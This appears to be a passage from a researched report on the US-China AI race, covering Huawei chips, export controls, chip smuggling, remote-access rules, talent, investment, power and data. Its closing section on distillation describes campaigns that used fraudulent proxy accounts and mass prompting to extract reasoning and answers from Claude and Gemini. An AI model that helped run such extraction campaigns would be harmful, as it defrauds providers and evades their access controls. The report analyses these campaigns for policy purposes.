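| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s | about 5 times |
| Link to other chips, each way | 1 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 times |

Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion operations for Rubin when it runs finished models, which would make the advantage 25 times. The sources disagree about the speed of Rubin's link to other chips. Tom's Hardware gives 2.6 TB/s, but Epoch AI's total of 260 TB/s for a rack of 72 chips works out to 3.6 TB/s per chip counting both directions, or 1.8 TB/s each way.

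The gap in arithmetic is much wider than the gap in memory bandwidth. To write a long answer, a chip must reread the model's weights and the KV cache for every token, so its speed often depends on bandwidth. The 950DT therefore lags less at serving models than it does in arithmetic. It may even compete on price. Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, against $40,000 for Nvidia's current B300, which would give the two chips the same bandwidth per dollar.

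Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. In theory, the full system can do as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or six and a half racks. But data moving between distant Huawei chips has to pass through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

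Software widens the gap further. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of the Chinese language models it examined were trained on Western hardware.

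Huawei runs large sites of its own. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Licensed sales that Beijing didn't want

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export rules, and Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of it. The chip is slow at arithmetic, so these imports were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then discouraged imports.

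The same thing happened with a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in January 2026. The rule opened the way for H200 sales to China, with each licence decided case by case. Its conditions, set out in the Federal Register, include a cap on shipments to China at half the number of H200s sold to American customers.

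Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these orders would have roughly doubled the compute in China. But Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying them in order to protect the Chinese chip industry, and shipments stalled at customs. The newsletter AI Central reports that in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

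The Institute for Progress opposed the sales for a different reason. The H200 uses the same type of memory as Nvidia's stronger B200, so if memory makers can't produce more of it, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for other customers. The institute estimates that those customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China would gain.

Gaming cards don't need such a licence. 80,000 Hours says Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 for AI work, choosing models just under the limits in the export rules. The usual limit is a little under a third of an H100's performance, so a million cards would add at most about 300,000 H100e on paper. They are less useful for training large models than that figure suggests, because they have slower memory and lack Nvidia's fast links between chips.

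### What smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

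The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find somewhere between 10% and 80% of it. The known cases don't settle much either, since two of them account for about nine tenths of the alleged total of 282,000 H100e, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI published in April 2026:

- American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.
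- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

A smaller case rests on firmer evidence. Hao Global made a plea deal in a case in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. In what appears to be the same case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand, according to 80,000 Hours. The network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. It would take hundreds of operations of that size to reach Epoch AI's median estimate, so the estimate depends on a few very large ones.

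Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict its chip supply, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. The fall suggests that enforcement can close a known smuggling route, though smugglers may have found others.

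### Chips that never enter China

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 Nvidia servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

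Counts of chips in China can mislead because they leave out the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Moonshot, which developed one of China's strongest models, rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026). Even a complete count of the chips in China could therefore miss most of those used for that model.

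BIS issued a rule targeting such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre that the supplier knows provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, but it doesn't ban renting itself.

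The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 16,000 points, so the limit is about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. A rented cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 would be almost three times the limit.

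Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also from a law firm, describes how BIS tried to block the obvious ways around the rule:

- Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't split a large cluster between them.
- The rule covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and intermediaries that train models for them.
- If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier must assume a prohibited use.
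- Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

The rule leaves some gaps. Chinese companies can rent fewer than 750 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for pre-training but adequate for serving a model. The rule also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. That could help a company like ByteDance, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

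Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one risk losing future supplies of American chips. Some companies reacted sooner. Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, relays reports that Nvidia told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

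The US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but VOA reports that the administration is divided over how to deal with the company. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures.

### The delays reported in November

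A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay so far partly on American developers' better defences against distillation. In Reuters' account, the chip rule was a reason to expect further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, which isn't quite what Reuters' sources said.

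Moonshot's expected delay has more to do with chips. The company has released a major model about every six months, but a source told Reuters that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between models if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips.

These reports come from a few anonymous people. Companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage, although Moonshot also has a reason to play it down, to reassure its investors and customers. The forecasts are at least specific enough to check by the summer of 2027.

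### Do the controls slow China or strengthen its chip industry?

Supporters of export controls point to what Chinese companies say and do. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The orders for two million H200s are better evidence than the quotation, because the companies were ready to pay for the chips. Heim explains that good Chinese models don't prove that controls have failed, because a country with few chips can still concentrate enough of them on one flagship model. It will then have fewer left for experiments, smaller companies and serving users.

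Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. SMIC plans to double its capacity for the type of chip Huawei needs. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chip production, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concludes that the controls have "supercharged" China's effort to supply itself. More use could improve Huawei's software, as Chinese developers find its faults and Huawei fixes them.

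Both sides can be right, because one is talking about China's AI developers and the other about its chipmakers. Export controls could slow the developers for years while bringing forward the day when Huawei can supply them. The argument about acceleration applies better to a ban on Nvidia's chips, which creates customers for Huawei, than to bans on chip-printing machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limit how many chips Huawei can make. While memory is the bottleneck, extra demand gives Huawei money and motivation but doesn't enable it to make many more chips.

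Beijing's treatment of the H200 further weakens the critics' argument that American controls protected Huawei. When the United States allowed sales of the chip, the Chinese government itself kept Huawei protected from competition. Anthropic adds that China began its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls, so some of Huawei's growth would probably have happened anyway.

For now the evidence that controls slow Chinese AI is stronger than the evidence that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. Three observations could change that:

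- Huawei's output with Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects about 1 million H100e in 2028. Several times that would suggest that China's chip industry is escaping the limits, although not that the controls caused it to.
- A frontier model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips and released on a normal schedule. This would show that losing Nvidia costs developers less than they claim.
- Huawei's sales if Beijing ever lets H200s in freely. A sharp fall would mean that the lack of American chips had been sustaining Huawei, and steady sales would mean that its customers had other reasons to stay.

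The November rule may provide a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. If a lack of compute is holding them back, those that rent abroad, like Moonshot, should slow down more than those with their own chips in China. American developers were tightening their defences against distillation in the same months, so a general slowdown would be weak evidence that chips were the cause. The test would need to compare companies that relied about equally on distillation but had different access to compute, and few outsiders know enough about either to do that.

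## Comparing talent, money, electricity and data

People who accept that Chinese developers have far fewer chips often argue that China has plenty of everything else: engineers, state money, power stations and the data of 1.4 billion people. Researchers have measured most of these resources, but it is harder to tell whether Chinese developers can use any of them to build better models while chips are scarce.

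### Where researchers trained and where they work

Most studies of AI talent count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the figures for 2019. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports a comparison of 2022 and 2025 by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of the research centre Carnegie China. The Economist made its own count for 2025.

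| Conference | First degree in China | Works in China | Works in the US | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | InfoCom |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% | InfoCom |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% | 32% | The Economist |

The two counts for 2025 differ by seven points on first degrees. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of about 4,000 and 10,280 authors, so at least one sample is probably skewed. But both counts put China ahead of the United States as a place to study and to work.

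China gained partly because more authors had studied there and partly because a larger share of them now work there. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, according to Carnegie China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives nearly the same figure from The Economist. If the share had stayed at 57%, China would have gained about half as much.

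Very few of the researchers in China are foreign. If 57% of authors took a first degree in China and 69% of those work there, they make up 39% of all authors, or nearly all of the 41% who work in China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. American employers recruit from both countries, and about 35% of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, as many as have an American one.

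The American share fell while the number of American-based authors rose. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The average paper also has more authors now. By a rough calculation, the number of authors more than doubled at American institutions and grew more than tenfold at Chinese ones.

Conference papers are a weak guide to who can build a frontier model. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while many of the best researchers in America work for secretive companies. Universities dominate the counts at ICLR, another leading conference. Ling reports in the South China Morning Post that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions there in 2026, and that the top four were all Chinese universities.

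### The people who built DeepSeek's models

The researchers named on DeepSeek's papers are a better sample, since they have certainly worked on a leading model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that only 24% of them had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers seven papers, including the V4 report, with 356 authors in total. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been at an American institution at some point. The home-grown share may be higher if the other 85 authors are mostly young people with no earlier publications.

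The core of the team has more foreign experience. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers on record. The 80 authors with American experience are the most cited group. But The Economist writes that no core contributor to R1 held a degree from outside China. Both can be true, because someone can spend a year abroad as a visiting student without taking a degree. DeepSeek's staff learned something from American institutions, but the company didn't need a core team with American degrees.

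### A hundred researchers, six years later

To see whether Chinese researchers were leaving America, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on an earlier study by the Paulson Institute, which had picked 175 NeurIPS papers from 2019 at random and traced their 675 authors. Of those authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 included 41 who worked for companies and 40 who were professors.

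This is close to the stay rate of about 90% that was usual among Chinese researchers with American doctorates before relations between the two countries worsened. With only 100 people, the true share could be from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would probably count as having stayed.

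The sample also leaves out everyone who never left China, everyone who reached America after 2019 and any departures since the 2025 update. Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge these gaps. They see America keeping the people it has while attracting fewer new ones, and call the trend "potentially ominous".

The Economist's figures look less reassuring for America. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China and a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This measure includes recent graduates and people who studied in countries other than the United States. It may also exaggerate the change, because a researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the count, while one who becomes a professor in Beijing stays in it. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked their 100 people whether or not they still published.

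Newer signs suggest that the flow to America has shrunk a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports an 89% fall in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Caixin Global's machine-written digest dates the fall from 2017 and says that the flow dropped by 80% in 2025 alone, which would mean that it had already roughly halved before then. These figures cover all nationalities. About 20% of Tsinghua University's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from about 50% before the pandemic, a careers adviser there told the Financial Times, according to 이's *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

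More researchers are moving back to China from the United States, but from a low base. Three recruiters told the Financial Times that they had helped about 30 researchers make the move in the year to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten the year before. They see only part of the market, but even several times that number would be small beside the thousands of Chinese researchers in America. iFeng's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), which describes AI geniuses going home in droves, notes that 535,600 Chinese students came home in 2025 while 570,600 left. Those figures cover every subject, so they are weak evidence about AI.

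The United States and China also restrict people's movement. The United States has limited visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers. China has adopted rules that let it impose exit bans of months or years on citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security.

### What a few returnees can do

Counting returnees understates their effect because some of them are exceptional. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, founded Moonshot, which later built Kimi K3. Two of the others took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

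Large Chinese companies have since recruited people who helped build American models. Wu Yonghui spent 17 years at Google and became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he joined ByteDance to run basic research in its AI division. Yao Shunyu, who earned a doctorate at Princeton, contributed to ReAct, a method that lets a model use tools such as search while it reasons. He then worked on agents at OpenAI and moved to Tencent in December 2025. According to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*, Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams in July 2026 and put him in charge of both.

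Such people know which experiments failed, information that American companies rarely publish, so they can save a new employer months of work without taking any documents. Yao has not run the merged unit long enough for anyone to judge his effect on Tencent's models. Some recruits also leave, including Pang Tianyu, who joined Tencent from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026 and reportedly left within nine months.

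### Headcount and pay

Chinese laboratories are much smaller than American ones. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Anthropic employs many people to sell and support its products, so the difference in the number of researchers is probably smaller. Even so, China's large pool of engineers doesn't mean each developer has a large team.

Estimates of pay in China conflict. Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones, while Ma, the director of Carnegie China, says pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Ma may be referring to offers made to highly sought-after candidates, and Qian may be referring to typical employees. Recruiters also say that some Chinese offers are worth more than Silicon Valley ones after tax and living costs.

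Qian adds that the chip shortage makes recruiting harder, because researchers in China have less freedom to try out ideas. Most returnees whose reasons are public mention other things. For example, a researcher from MIT who joined Z.ai said on a podcast that he had come back for his wife.

China leads in training researchers, and its developers no longer need America to train their researchers. But a lack of talent does not limit their models today. Hiring another researcher helps a laboratory less when it has too few chips for the good researchers it already employs than when it has chips to spare.

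### Investment, state funds and revenue

Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. In generative AI, which includes language models, American companies received about 110 times as much as Chinese ones.

These figures count financing rounds, so they leave out what Alibaba, ByteDance or Google spend from their own profits. They also exclude China's guidance funds, through which the state invests in favoured industries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of just under $8 billion a year. Adding that average to the Chinese figure for 2025 would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 14.

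State money makes more difference over a longer period. Since 2013, private investors have put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones, almost six times as much. Adding all $184 billion of state money to the Chinese total would reduce the American lead to about 2.4 times. This comparison favors China, because some of the state money was spent before 2013 and much of it probably went to companies that don't build general models.

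Spending on data centres and equipment is a better guide to the frontier. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion in 2025. Estimates for China range from under $40 billion, for five companies that don't include ByteDance, to $98 billion. On these estimates, the American companies spent roughly 3.6 to nine times as much.

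American developers also earn far more from their models than Chinese ones. Stanford estimates annual revenue at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*. Anthropic has since grown quickly, and in August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put its annualised revenue above $65 billion. Comparable figures for China are hard to find because DeepSeek and ByteDance are private companies, and Alibaba and Tencent earn most of their money from other businesses. Chan judges American companies "far more commercially successful" in direct revenue from models, partly because Chinese companies give their weights away.

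Valuations suggest that investors expect this to continue. Moonshot raised money in the summer of 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, less than a fifth of Anthropic's valuation in September 2025. Chinese developers also face low prices at home. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, and that the government subsidises their use of models to compensate.

Money matters at the frontier mainly because it buys compute. Export controls weaken that link for Chinese companies. Chan thinks start-ups are short of both money and chips. More state funding would help Moonshot pay its rent, but it couldn't by itself get the company the chips that American rules block.

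### Twice the electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but has about four times as many people. Qian points out that China therefore has less electricity per person, and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point shows that Chinese data centres are short of power. The stronger argument against China's electricity advantage is that its data centres don't have enough chips to use the power.

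Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at peak demand. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it would need roughly three gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as everyone else's. Chinese chips are less efficient, so the real figure is probably higher, but even several times as much would be a small load for China's grid.

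Cheap power helps China somewhat. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, which makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips. But Luong notes that data centres in these regions were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Electricity would become a real advantage for China if America ran short of power for its chips, or if Huawei could make many more chips.

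### Does surveillance help to train models?

Qian concludes that Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, despite the common belief that China's cameras, apps and large population give its developers more training data. Language models learn mainly from text and code, and they learn very little about programming or mathematics from street footage. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, by Qian's figures. Much of what Chinese people write is on platforms such as WeChat, which outside crawlers can't read and whose owners have little reason to share data with rivals.

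China's National Data Administration, however, reports that Chinese-language data make up 60 to 80% of the training data for most domestic models, according to Luong. The agency exists to promote Chinese data, and "most domestic models" includes many that are far from the frontier, so the figure may not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot. If it did, it would hardly be an advantage, because those developers would be training mainly on a small part of the world's text.

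Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote in the People's Daily in April 2025 that high-quality data in China were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Luong, who cites the article, adds that data security law restricts how companies share personal data, censors keep deleting web pages, and some foreign providers block Chinese visitors.

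A large population could also help by giving developers conversations to learn from. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. But Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Google and Meta have far larger and more varied user bases worldwide. And the data that matter most now are difficult post-training tasks with answers that a program or an expert can check, rather than user conversations. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories still buy such tasks because their own industry for producing them is young.

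China's best claim to an advantage is its data from factories and robots. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products using camera data, which cut equipment repairs by 20% and saves about $140,000 a year. Such data could help China lead in industrial AI, but there is little sign so far that they improve general models.

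### Winning users is a different achievement

Chinese developers are ahead in open-weight models. In August 2025 their models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Seven of the ten most downloaded models there in late 2025 were Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed 700 million downloads, and other developers have built more than 180,000 models from it.

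The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a ByteDance tool for describing videos, adapted from a small Qwen model. With about seven billion parameters, one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, it is not a frontier model. People choose such a model because it is free, does one job well and runs on cheap hardware. Hugging Face also can't count the use of closed models, and most people who use American frontier models use closed ones. Meta was not the leading developer even when its Llama models held the position Qwen holds now.

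Luong argues that well-known open models help new companies attract staff, capital and customers, and that Chinese developers save money by building on each other's work. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige abroad and damage to American companies' revenue among the motives for publishing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, where a free or cheap product makes customers dependent on the services around it. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed suggests that it now sees more profit in charging for its best model.

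### How much these advantages matter, and when

Qian argues that none of these advantages removes the shortage of chips, so none could put Chinese developers ahead of American ones during the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes. Even if Chinese researchers began leaving America in large numbers, they would need time to change what Chinese laboratories can build.

The opposing case is about the longer term. Luong expects small, specialised models to create much of AI's economic value, and thinks Chinese factories will produce the data to improve them without needing the best chips. According to a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, leading in language models doesn't automatically spread AI through the physical economy. That also takes local governments, investors and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor.

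Qian and Luong disagree less than they seem to, because Qian is judging frontier models over the next few months or years, and Luong the economy that follows. Qian has the better evidence on the frontier. The main exception is talent over a longer period. According to figures from the data company Digital Science, cited by The Economist, students make up 47% of China's AI researchers, compared with about 30% in the West. Many of them will be doing their best work in the 2030s. If Chinese factories can supply enough chips by then, China will already have the researchers and electricity to use them.

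## Checking the charge that Chinese models are trained on American ones

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that this could lead Americans to overestimate China, because it makes Chinese models look more independently developed than they are. They compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. Learning from an American model such as Claude doesn't make a Chinese model any less capable today. But if the charge is true, Chinese developers might struggle to build their next models once American ones became harder to copy.

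### From a prompt to training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software and has a short program that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty.

1. The developer sends the program to the teacher and asks for a correction.
2. The teacher returns a corrected program, and the developer stores the prompt and the answer together as one record.
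3. The developer runs the corrected program and throws the record away if the program still crashes.
4. It repeats this with many thousands of other faulty programs.
5. It trains the student to produce the recorded answer when given the prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the prompt x and predicts the recorded answer one token at a time, and training reduces the average error:

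L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token. A token the student gave a 20% chance adds 1.61 to the sum, and one it gave an 80% chance adds 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the recorded tokens more likely. After training on enough varied records, the student also becomes more likely to check for empty lists in programs it has never seen.

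If the record holds only the answer, the student gets just the corrected line. A record of the teacher's reasoning also shows that an average divides by the length of the list, that an empty list has length zero, and that dividing by zero causes the crash. For a coding agent, the record can include which files the teacher opened, which tests it ran and what it did when a test failed. Reasoning and tool use are more useful to a distiller than answers alone because the same steps work on other problems. Many American developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

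A developer can also use the teacher model without copying its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or to grade their own model's attempts. The grades can then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Grading matters most when no simple program can check the answer, such as whether a large piece of software still works after being rewritten in another language.

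Training on a teacher's answers doesn't give the developer its weights or code. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that a leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes and that no collection of answers contains them. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't steal a whole model. The student's makers still need their own design, a pre-trained model and the chips to run it. DeepSeek could therefore have invented its attention methods and also trained on Claude's answers.

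### When distillation needs permission

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner notes. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and most people accept this as long as the researchers don't build a competing product.

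Distillation is adversarial when a developer trains a competing model on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese customers therefore use proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and resell access. A programmer in Shanghai who uses one of these services to fix a website breaks Anthropic's rules without training a model, so a fraudulent account alone doesn't show that anyone was distilling Claude.

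CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that did the same thing to Claude would break the same contract but would not meet that definition.

### The first accusations

OpenAI first said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The letter also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

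Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. As CNAS points out, the group did not explicitly identify who was behind the campaigns it documented. Its report is therefore evidence that such campaigns happen, but not that a particular Chinese company ran them.

The most detailed accusation came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. According to Anthropic, all three targeted reasoning, coding or tool use, and DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives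 to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The US government also made the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent a memo to federal agencies. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he also warned that the resulting products might match American ones only on selected benchmarks. Testers found something close to this in 2026, but their findings aren't evidence of how the models came to be that way.

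### Alibaba and the September reports

Anthropic has accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter to two US senators on 10 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Accusations of distillation also immediately followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

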